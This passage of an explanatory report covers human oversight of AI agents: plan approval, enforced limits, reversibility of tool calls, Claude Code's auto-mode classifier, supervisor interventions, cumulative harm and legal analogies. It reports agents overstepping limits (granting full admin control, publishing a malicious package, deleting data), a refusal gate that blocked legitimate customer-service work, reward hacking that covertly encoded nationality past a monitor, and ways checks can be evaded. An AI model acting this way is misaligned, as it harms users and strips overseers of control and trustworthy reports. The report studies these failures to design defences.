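*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to such a test. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent's initial plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither. All said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

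The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither.

| Task | Initial plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

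People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. He et al. suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were well organized and covered most of what the task required. They count trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which seems too harsh for the credit card plan, since it usually worked. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust, because it failed every time and nearly nine in ten people trusted it.

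The user wanted two currency trades, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out a trade. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but it is easy to overlook when the plan mentions both trades.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. It raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the agent then succeeded in 10 to 13 percent of runs instead of none. But people also made the three correct plans worse, lowering their scores from a perfect 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and in the alarm task the success rate dropped from around 92 percent to below 80. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration.

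A good plan did not guarantee a good result either. Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, the agent got 235 wrong. In nearly half of these failures it entered a wrong detail, and in most of the rest it failed to produce a valid action. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could step in during execution, they raised the success rate for that task from about 5 percent to about 22 percent.

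The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail today. The findings about trust will probably hold up better because they concern people, although the participants had only small bonuses at stake. A stronger model would write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws might be even harder to spot.

### What developers do with plans

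Professional developers put more work into plans than the participants in these experiments did. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this work co-planning and count it among four forms of oversight, along with setting limits in advance, monitoring the agent as it works and reviewing the results afterwards. The developers they interviewed questioned the agent's choices, asked it to revise the plan and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves when the agent kept misunderstanding what they wanted.

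One developer learned to approve agents' plans after leaving agents to work alone. An agent would make an important technical decision, lose track of it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project. The developer found it hard to judge how much detail to give. Agents often missed requirements that an experienced colleague would take for granted, such as security, but spelling out everything could take more time than the agent saved.

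More worryingly, some of the developers also relied on the plan after the agent had finished. They assumed the agent had followed it, and they checked the plan instead of reading all the code. But the plan records only what the agent proposed to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues also report a mismatch between agents' accounts of their work and the work itself, so a stated plan may not reveal what is driving the model's behavior.

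### Making the plan enforceable

An office can have the harness enforce the plan instead of relying on the agent to follow it. Approval then sets limits on which tools the agent may use, whom it may contact and how much it may spend. The harness blocks anything outside those limits until somebody approves a change. This works whether the agent departs from the plan because of a mistake, a misleading web page or a motive that was not apparent from the plan.

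Zhu and Cai also propose that the service carrying out an action authorize it separately, after the harness has checked it. In the benefits office, the system that holds bank records could refuse a request for an account unrelated to the case, even if the harness had let it through by mistake. For agents that run for long periods, they recommend budget limits, conditions for renewing permissions and a way to revoke them.

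Parts of this design already exist. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites the agent may visit, and it asks the user before going anywhere else. Claude Code's automatic mode can check whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination. Users can also add rules against actions they never want it to approve.

An incident at Anthropic shows how exact the limits need to be. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check, which relies on a classifier, blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. A plan with the step "set up billing access" would have covered both roles, so a person could have approved it without realizing that the agent was about to grant full control. A fixed rule that allowed only the read-only role would have been more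 dependable than the classifier, but someone would have had to write it beforehand.

The limits also need a threshold for new approval. The European directive applies to changes in a plan as well as to the original, but authorities need to assess minor changes only if they are likely to have significant environmental effects. Under a similar rule, an agent could repeat a failed search or change the order of its inquiries without asking, but it would need approval to contact someone new, open other records or spend more money. If it had to ask about every small change, users would soon become irritated, as the people who tested Magentic-UI did.

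### A plan for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits agent's plan covers every remaining step of the case, from checking the records to suspending the payment. Besides looking for errors, the caseworker can consider alternatives while the office still has a choice of methods, as the European directive requires of public authorities. She might decide that the office should ask the household for payslips before it contacts the employer, a choice that is much less useful once the employer has read the letter.

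After she makes this change, the harness could turn the plan into the following limits.

| Part of the plan | What the agent may do | What needs new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Check bank records | Read two named accounts for the past six months | Reading another account or an earlier period |
| Check the address | Search the address register for this household | Searching for relatives or neighbours |
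| Ask about wages | Request payslips from the household and, if none arrive within 14 days, send one standard letter to the named employer | Sending a second letter or contacting anyone else |
| Pay for records | Spend up to $20 | Spending more |
| Draft a finding | Save a draft in the case file | Sending the draft to anyone |
| Suspend the payment | Nothing | The suspension, which a caseworker decides separately |

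If the bank records show wages from a second employer, the agent can't write to that company without the caseworker's approval. It has to propose an amendment and show her the deposits, so she decides with evidence she didn't have when she approved the original plan. The Supreme Court saw this as one of the advantages of waiting for a particular logging project. The caseworker will also have new evidence when she decides on the suspension, because the harness keeps that decision out of the plan.

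The letter to the first employer is different because the agent will send it without another decision if the payslips don't arrive. The caseworker should therefore consider it as carefully as if she were posting it herself that day.

These limits can also catch some errors that approval alone would miss, such as a wrong account number. If the harness takes the permitted numbers from the case file, it can refuse any others. However, it cannot check whether the original flag was justified, and it will enforce the plan even if the plan is bad.

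The office also has to decide who writes the limits. If the agent drafts them for each case, a caseworker may approve an overly broad limit as easily as the participants in He and colleagues' study trusted the currency plan. It would be safer for the office to set standard limits for each kind of inquiry and have the harness highlight any exceptions the agent requests. The caseworker could then focus on those exceptions and on whether the household should face an inquiry at all.

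## Tool calls that have effects of their own

Under the benefits office's plan, the agent can write to an employer if the household does not send its payslips. Suppose the agent sends that letter on a Monday, and on Tuesday the caseworker discovers the flag was a mistake and closes the case. The office never makes a decision about the household, so a court might regard everything that happened as preparation, even though the employer has read the letter.

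A tool call takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, and abandoning the task may not undo that effect. A flag or a plan leaves time for a check because it does harm mainly through what people and software do with it later.

### What a call does and who can reverse it

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, distinguishes an agent's context from the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting text from it, but it can only partly undo changes to the outside world. The theory classes an action as irreversible if no remedy exists or if the remedy is too burdensome. Whether a remedy is too burdensome may depend on who bears the burden, so it helps to ask who can reverse a call as well as whether anybody can.

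| What the call does | Example | Who can reverse it | What the reversal costs or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Opens a bank record | Nobody, though the record itself needs no repair | Deleting copies does not undo any use of the information |
| Writes locally | Edits a draft in the case file | The agent, if it kept the earlier version | Little, unless a colleague has since edited the draft |
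| Deletes | Removes a document | Whoever controls the backup | Staff time, or the document itself if there is no backup |
| Spends | Pays for a records search | The seller, if it agrees to a refund | A fee, or the full price |
| Sends outside | Writes to an employer | Nobody | A correction may help, but the employer still knows |
| Grants access | Makes a contractor an administrator | Another administrator | Anything the contractor did in the meantime |

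Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale that software can apply before a call runs. It has five classes:

- *no effect*, for calls that change nothing outside the agent;
- *restorable*, if the agent can put everything back exactly as it was;
- *compensable*, if a known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost;
- *hard to recover*, if recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort;
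- *irreversible*, for disclosures, permanent destruction and anything else that nobody can recall or make good.

Under the suggested policy, an agent may make restorable changes and report them afterwards, but it must ask before each call that is hard to recover from. It may never make an irreversible call on its own.

A change counts as "restorable" only if somebody has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log might supply the record, but it does not give anyone the authority to restore the earlier state.

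Applying the scale takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 real tools with help from AI, and classed 62 percent as having no effect and 21 percent as irreversible. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75, and 67 of the other 73 were rated in a more serious class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. This suggests that an office can't settle how to classify tools just by adopting a list of definitions, though the comparison was not an independent test of accuracy.

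An agent that has irreversible tools may seldom use them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers and judged 0.8 percent irreversible. At that rate, 200 calls would include one or two irreversible ones, few enough for a person to check. But Claude judged each call without seeing the rest of the task, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. An agent whose main job is sending letters would need many more checks.

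The strictest response to a call marked irreversible is to refuse it, which Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested in *POLAR*. Their software looks for steps that would reverse a proposed change and scores each from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score 1, a partial remedy such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses any change that scores below 0.8.

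Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The two generally strongest models did worse in five of their six combinations, and one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in the shop. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some refusals may have been worthwhile. But customers often want something irreversible, and an agent that always refuses can't do the job, so asking a person is usually better than refusing.

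### Why the command does not settle it

Programmers use the command `git push` to upload code to a shared store, or repository. Uploading to their team's private repository is routine, but the same command may leak the company's code if the repository is public. Anthropic explains that this is why Claude Code checks the destination first.

The check could still miss a leak. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host, name or other information available to the classifier indicates otherwise, so a public repository with an uninformative name could pass as private. Even in a private repository, the rules allow confidential code but not passwords or personal data.

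Even a "read" may send data out, because a request to a website can carry it. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded runs in which hidden instructions had made an agent do what an attacker wanted, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. A simple rule that paused the agent before it changed anything would have caught 18 of these actions. Their own software, which also treated web requests as a possible leak once the agent had read data, would have caught all 29 and asked for only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from how it treated web requests, so it may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

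Whether an undo command works also depends on what has happened since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and somebody else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's change along with the agent's. In another experiment, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had at the start, so the undo would have passed a test that compared only those two states.

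They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored text in a more elaborate editor. The experiments were small and they chose cases where they expected trouble, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

### How Claude Code checks a call

Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of a check that considers more than the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the company's later posts and documentation describe how a proposed call moves through it:

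1. Fixed rules apply first. Users and their employers can make Claude Code refuse certain commands or always ask about them. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder normally go ahead without further review.
2. Most other calls go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls.
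3. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. More than 20 default rules cover things like deleting stored data, turning off logging, running unfamiliar code and interfering with other people's jobs.
4. It makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If that decision is to block, it considers the call again with written reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms.
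5. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running with no user to ask, it stops.

Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from swaying it toward a bad decision, for example by writing that the user has implicitly agreed. Withholding tool results keeps out hostile instructions from web pages and files. But without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

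A user's explicit request can override many of the classifier's rules. For example, Claude may overwrite the code's shared history if the user directly tells it to, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". However, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending private data to an outside destination, even at the user's request, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An absolute rule is sensible here because a leak is permanent.

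The rule still depends on a language model to detect calls that break it. Anthropic reports that in an early test, the classifier let through 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in most cases because it detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as permission. For actions that must never happen, the documentation recommends a fixed rule that applies before the classifier runs.

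Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
- Claude chose full administrative control when someone had asked only for read-only billing access, the case that showed how exact a plan's limits need to be.

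In each case, Claude then found a safer way to continue or asked the user. None of these actions was the purpose of the task. The report is the clearest example, because a reviewer who saw only the result might have been satisfied that colleagues could now read it.

Anthropic is the only source for these cases, which it chose to support its decision to make auto mode the default. It does not say how many similar actions got through, though its earlier post lists some harmful actions from its incident log, including one in which Claude misunderstood an instruction and deleted shared code branches. The three cases are good evidence that capable agents attempt such actions during ordinary work, but they do not show how reliably the check stops them.

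### Whether stepping in helps

Blocking a bad action doesn't necessarily make the task succeed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured whether intervening just before an irreversible action improved the outcome. Small AI models handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online retailer, and a second model supervised each run. Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the work was finished, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action. It could let the agent proceed or, once per run, substitute an action of its own, and it wasn't told whether the run would fail.

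The simulation could return to the exact state before an intervention. Canale and Soulis inserted the supervisor's action and let the same agent finish the task five times. They then repeated this with the agent's original action as a placebo, in case the agent would have recovered anyway. For a run with an intervention, the score in percentage points was:

$$\text{net score} = 100\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{original}}) - 5$$

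Here $s_{\text{new}}$ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded with the supervisor's action, and $s_{\text{original}}$ is the share that succeeded with the agent's own action. The 5 points are a fixed penalty for intervening. A run without an intervention scored zero.

Five supervisors each watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | Needless interventions | Effect of these on successful runs, before the charge | Net score over all runs |
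|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +0.8 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 | +18.1 |

Every supervisor helped, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the best one, so an office may not need the most expensive model for this job. The runs averaged 17 irreversible actions, far more than you would expect from Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent, so the price of each check matters in this kind of work.

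Needless interventions did almost no harm apart from the fixed charge. The supervisor usually replaced the agent's refund or email with its own, and the agent still completed the task. But Canale and Soulis kept only successful runs that succeeded again in at least four of five replays, so these runs were probably hard to derail. A wrong correction can do damage. In a separate part of the study, where models diagnosed failed runs afterwards, one model changed the amount of a refund. The agent had succeeded in three of five attempts with its own action, but in none after the change.

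The mix of runs also overstates the supervisors' benefit, because 71 percent of the runs were failures and most real tasks fail less often. If the interventions worked as well elsewhere and each needless one lost exactly 5 points, Gemini 3.8 Flash would break even when about one run in 100 was heading for failure. GPT-6 Luna, which interrupted more of the successful runs, would need about one in 18. These figures are rough because they rest on only 25 successful runs, but they suggest that when failures are uncommon, it matters a lot that a supervisor rarely interrupts good work.

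The timing of the interventions may explain why GPT-6.1 Sol came last. It was among the best at diagnosing the same failures afterwards, gaining 45.2 points, but it gained only 30.6 when supervising live. It tended to step in early, and 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the others. The agent could still make the same mistake later, even after reading the right document, while correcting the refund just before it goes out relies less on the agent.

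### When an agent treats a real action as a test

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. In its reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages. One of the systems exposed its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. The session later ran out of time while the model was preparing another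 package, so a reviewer who checked only finished results would have had none to examine.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the website was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. It downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. The deletion was one of about 2,000 tool calls, and the model treated it like any other step in the exercise.

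The record of the Mythos 5 incident shows that the model settled on its plan within about 70 actions but did not publish a package until about action 1,400. A checkpoint on publication would therefore still have been in time.

Asking the model at that moment whether it might be doing harm would have been much less useful. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked it that question. Soon after choosing the plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88 percent of its answers that real systems might be affected, but by the time it published, it almost never did. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. This is good evidence for auto mode's practice of withholding the agent's explanations.

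Instructions also had less effect when they came earlier. When Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems the exercise covered, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. An office that states its limits when it approves a plan should therefore not rely on the agent to keep following them.

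Anthropic also tested auto mode on the records. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the actions of an internal research model that broke into strangers' systems. Anthropic suggests that this last case looked unusually like a normal exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. A check at the right step can still fail if the checker accepts the same false premise as the agent.

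These are the company's findings about its own models, and many come from replays of edited records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Is it enough to check what cannot be undone?

The evidence so far favours a simple rule of checking only the calls that nobody can undo. This rule would have covered the malicious package and most of the actions that auto mode stopped, but it works less well in the benefits office.

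*Reading private records.* Opening a household's bank record changes nothing, so under *Revisable by Design* there would be nothing to roll back. Auto mode also lets ordinary file reads through without running its classifier, which is reasonable for a programmer's own code. Yet retrieving patients' medical records was among the riskier groups of calls in Anthropic's survey, averaging 4.4 on a ten-point scale. If the agent opens the wrong family's account, the office has intruded on that family even if the agent never tells anyone what it found.

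Permission is a better test than reversibility here, and the account limits in the approved plan already apply it. Nobody can undo a disclosure to the agent, so if the rule counted that as irreversible, the office would have to check every read.

The rule correctly requires a check before the agent writes to an employer, because nobody can recall the letter once it is sent. The Court of Justice faulted the European Commission for much the same reason, after the Commission gave Akzo's documents to a competitor before Akzo could go to court. But the rule would also require a check before the agent sent the household a receipt for its payslips. Nobody can recall that message either, but in this case it hardly matters. An office that checked both equally carefully would waste much of its reviewers' time.

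The rule could also overlook a letter if updating a wage record makes another program notify the employer automatically. Waghmare and Sufi's scale classifies a change that triggers an incidental notice by how easily someone can reverse the change, so the update might count as restorable. They acknowledge that the boundary between an incidental notice and an intended disclosure needs clearer guidance. The office would have to find out what its other software does when the agent changes a record.

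*Stopping a payment.* The office can restart a payment in minutes and send the missing money. A gate like Kang and colleagues' could give the suspension a perfect score if its designers had listed restarting the payment as its exact reverse. But suppose the agent stops the payment three days before the rent is due, and the household falls behind and the landlord evicts it. When the office discovers its mistake two months later, it sends the full back payment, but this does not undo the eviction.

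Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can cause serious harm before anybody compensates for it, and they do not offer their scale as a substitute for judging severity. In this case, the office can reverse the payment stop but not its consequences, and the household can reverse neither. Like the donors in *First Choice*, the household suffers while it waits for others to act.

The office therefore has to compare how long it usually takes to find and correct a mistake with how long a household can manage without the money. If the correction would come too late, a caseworker should check the suspension before it takes effect, even if the payment is easy to restart. The office could also give the household 14 days' notice and keep paying in the meantime, so that the household has a chance to point out an error before it misses a payment.

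## Harm that builds up from innocuous steps

A caseworker who approves a letter or a suspension judges one action at a time. But the benefits agent may take hundreds of steps in a case and open several cases on the same household. Together, these steps may do serious harm even if each one is acceptable on its own.

### Four kinds of accumulation

Errors can compound when each later step would make sense if the earlier one were right. The agent reads a monthly payslip as if it covered four weeks, so it multiplies the wage by 13 instead of 12 and overstates the yearly income by about 8 percent, which puts the household over the income limit. The agent then searches the bank records for undeclared wages and mistakes a grandmother's regular gifts for pay from a second job.

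Even a low error rate matters over a long task. If each of 200 steps has a 0.5 percent chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 63 percent:

$$1-(1-0.005)^{200}\approx 0.63$$

The errors are probably not independent, though, because a model tends to misread the same kind of payslip in the same way, and a wrong figure affects every step that uses it. At this rate the agent makes an average of one error per case, but the share of cases with an error depends on how the errors are distributed. It could be as low as 0.5 percent, if the agent gets every step wrong in one garbled file out of 200 and makes no errors in the rest, or as high as 100 percent, if every case contains exactly one error. Clustering means that fewer cases contain errors, but those cases contain more of them. The agent may also catch some of its own mistakes, and many mistakes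 are harmless, so 63 percent is not the chance of a wrongful suspension.

Facts can reveal more together than they do separately. The bank records show a small parking charge every Tuesday. The employer's reply mentions unpaid leave on Tuesdays, and a map search places the car park at a cancer hospital. If the draft finding lists all three facts, anyone who opens the file can guess that somebody in the household is having treatment. The office didn't need to know that to check the household's income.

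An agent can take a large sum through deductions that each fall below the threshold for review. Suppose an office requires a caseworker to review any deduction above $250, and its agent concludes that a household owes money. The agent deducts $240 a week for 40 weeks, a total of $9,600, and nobody reviews any of the deductions. A single demand for $9,600 would have gone to a caseworker at once. The agent may not have meant to avoid review, since small instalments are also easier on the household.

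An agent's early commitments can narrow later choices. The agent writes to the employer first, books an interview with the household for three weeks later, and puts off asking for payslips until then. The deadline for correcting next month's payment passes before the interview. When the caseworker gets the file, she can only suspend the payment or let the office pay an amount she believes is wrong.

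Checking single steps more accurately would help with compounding errors, because at least one step is wrong. It would help much less with the deductions or the missed deadline, where every step may be correct when judged alone. People can also exploit this weakness by splitting a harmful request into parts that each look harmless.

### How law judges a series as a whole

Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades, because a developer can divide a large project into parts that are each too small to require an assessment. A 1985 European directive required authorities to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before approving them, but it let countries set size thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland set them at 70 hectares for new forests, 100 for land reclamation and 50 for peat extraction.

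In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice found all three thresholds unlawful because they were based only on size, although even a small project can do great damage in a sensitive place. Ireland had also failed to ensure that developers could not avoid the rules by splitting projects.

The Court's examples included the Burren, a limestone region in County Clare. A survey had found 59 recent reclamation sites there, covering 256 hectares, an average of little more than four each. The work had destroyed limestone pavement and archaeological remains to make way for pasture, without any impact assessment. Ireland replied that the sites covered only a tiny part of the Burren's roughly 30,000 hectares, but the Court held that together they were likely to have significant effects.

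Ireland kept a kind of running total for forests, counting adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But several developers could still plant next to one another without needing an assessment, as long as each stayed within 70 hectares.

Ireland also objected that the European Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The European Court of Justice said the Commission did not have to, because the fault lay in the wording of the rules and the directive was meant to prevent damage. An office can examine its thresholds in the same way before an agent harms anybody. If the only limit is $250 on each weekly deduction, an agent can take $13,000 a year from a household without review.

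American law gives agencies more freedom to decide which actions to study together. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions they propose. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted a single study of coal development across the Northern Great Plains before officials allowed any more of it. The Court refused to require one because no agency had proposed a plan for the region, and without a plan nobody could predict how much mining there would be. The Court also let agencies decide which proposals to study together, as long as they did not act arbitrarily.

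*Kleppe* did recognize cumulative effects. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) quotes its rule that when several proposals pending before an agency at the same time will have a cumulative impact on a region, their consequences "must be considered together". That rule would cover an agent that schedules all 40 deductions on the first day, but not an agent that decides on one deduction each week, because only one would ever be pending.

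In 2025, the Court narrowed the required studies in a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not studying the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. All eight justices who took part disagreed. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the regulator did not have to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. Judges must also largely defer to an agency about where one project ends and another begins.

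It is uncertain how much of *Kleppe* survives. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of later decisions, notes that the justices did not specifically address cumulative effects. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the ruling still curtails the study of them by making an agency's jurisdiction decisive. NAEP, the US association of environmental professionals, counted four cases in 2025 that involved claims about split or connected projects. The agencies won all four, but that is too few cases to show that such claims are now hopeless.

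Kranz and Perls object that the Court assumed other authorities would review the drilling and refining, when those reviews may never happen. An office can make the same mistake if the team that approves bank searches assumes that the team that approves letters is watching the whole case. The office has less excuse, because judges defer partly on the ground that the project is somebody else's responsibility, while a manager can choose to treat 40 deductions as one decision.

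An older American test is still useful. Courts and agencies have asked whether part of a project has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth doing without the rest. A search that confirms an address passes this test, but the seventh of 40 instalments fails it because it makes sense only as part of the whole repayment.

The law on police searches treats accumulated information similarly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered 127 days of phone-company records that placed a robbery suspect's phone at nearly 13,000 points. Earlier cases had generally let the police obtain business records without a warrant. Five of the nine justices made an exception for these records because together they revealed so much about a person's life. The ruling covered requests for seven or more days of records and left shorter periods open. A threshold like this is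 a practical way to limit accumulation, though any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

### Software in several parts

A provider could take advantage of the AI Act's exception for preparatory tasks by splitting a system into parts. For example, it could divide a benefits system into one program that extracts wages from payslips, another that matches them to bank deposits and a third that lists the differences, then claim the exception for each.

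The European Commission's draft guidelines would close this route. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, providers must assess a system as a whole if its components have a combined purpose, or joint outputs, that materially influence a decision about a person in a high-risk area. This includes agents that coordinate their actions. A component can be left out only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A tool that translates letters might lose its exemption if the benefits agent relied on the translations to assess claims.

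The software industry group BSA opposes the rule. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), it objects that the maker of a harmless component could become responsible for a high-risk system because another company, which the maker does not control, built the component into it. The Act already makes whoever changes a system's purpose in this way responsible for the result. BSA also complains that "material influence" has no reliable boundary and could extend to an entire business process.

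The complaint about responsibility is reasonable, since the maker of a translation tool may never learn what its customers do with it. But that complaint concerns who should be responsible for the combination, and somebody still has to assess the combination.

### Models that learn a trick with several steps

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. It aims to prevent these hacks even when the overseer cannot recognize them.

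Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the model to choose each step $i$ for the sake of its own reward and all the later ones:

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\cdots$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A model can therefore learn to take a step now that makes a later evaluation easier to fool. The remedy is to drop the later rewards and replace them with an overseer's forecast:

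$$r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, which the overseer makes without seeing what follows. The method is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

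Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

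In the second setting, the model had to summarize a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

The model with ordinary training learned to pass the applicant's nationality to itself through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but expressed more doubt about the same figures when the teacher was English. The monitor hardly ever objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions had depended on nationality. The MONA model's performance did not change.

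In the third setting, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simple grid. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but the MONA agent did not learn to block it.

In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same step-by-step feedback, so scoring every step, as process supervision does, was not enough to prevent the trick. The difference came from whether the model could gain from an early step's effect on a later one.

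Training with MONA almost always yields less measured reward than ordinary training, and it gives up good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer can't see their point in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder until it helped win the game. They think the models of early 2025 probably don't need MONA and recommend better monitoring first.

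The remedy also fails if the overseer's forecast relies on real results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that takes only one step. If the benefits agent were rewarded for each $240 as it came in, every deduction would bring an immediate reward, and MONA would do little to discourage the series.

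### Combined answers and whole histories

Agents can also leak information that no single answer contains. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) examines groups of agents whose answers were harmless separately but revealed something private when a questioner combined them. Telling the agents to reason step by step blocked only about 39 percent of the sensitive requests. Having them consider what the questioner might be trying to infer blocked up to 97 percent, but they then completed fewer harmless tasks. Agents that pooled what they knew about earlier disclosures and voted on whether to answer struck the best balance, scoring 79.8 percent on a measure of both protecting secrets and answering legitimate questions.

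Reading the whole history helps, but it is far from infallible. In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave agents an ordinary task and a harmful one to carry out secretly. Other models then read the records and rated how suspicious they were. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen harmful record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 87 percent of the time. Newer monitors may do better, but newer agents may also hide more. The test does not show how many of the harmful records contained a single step that would have been enough to reveal the harmful task.

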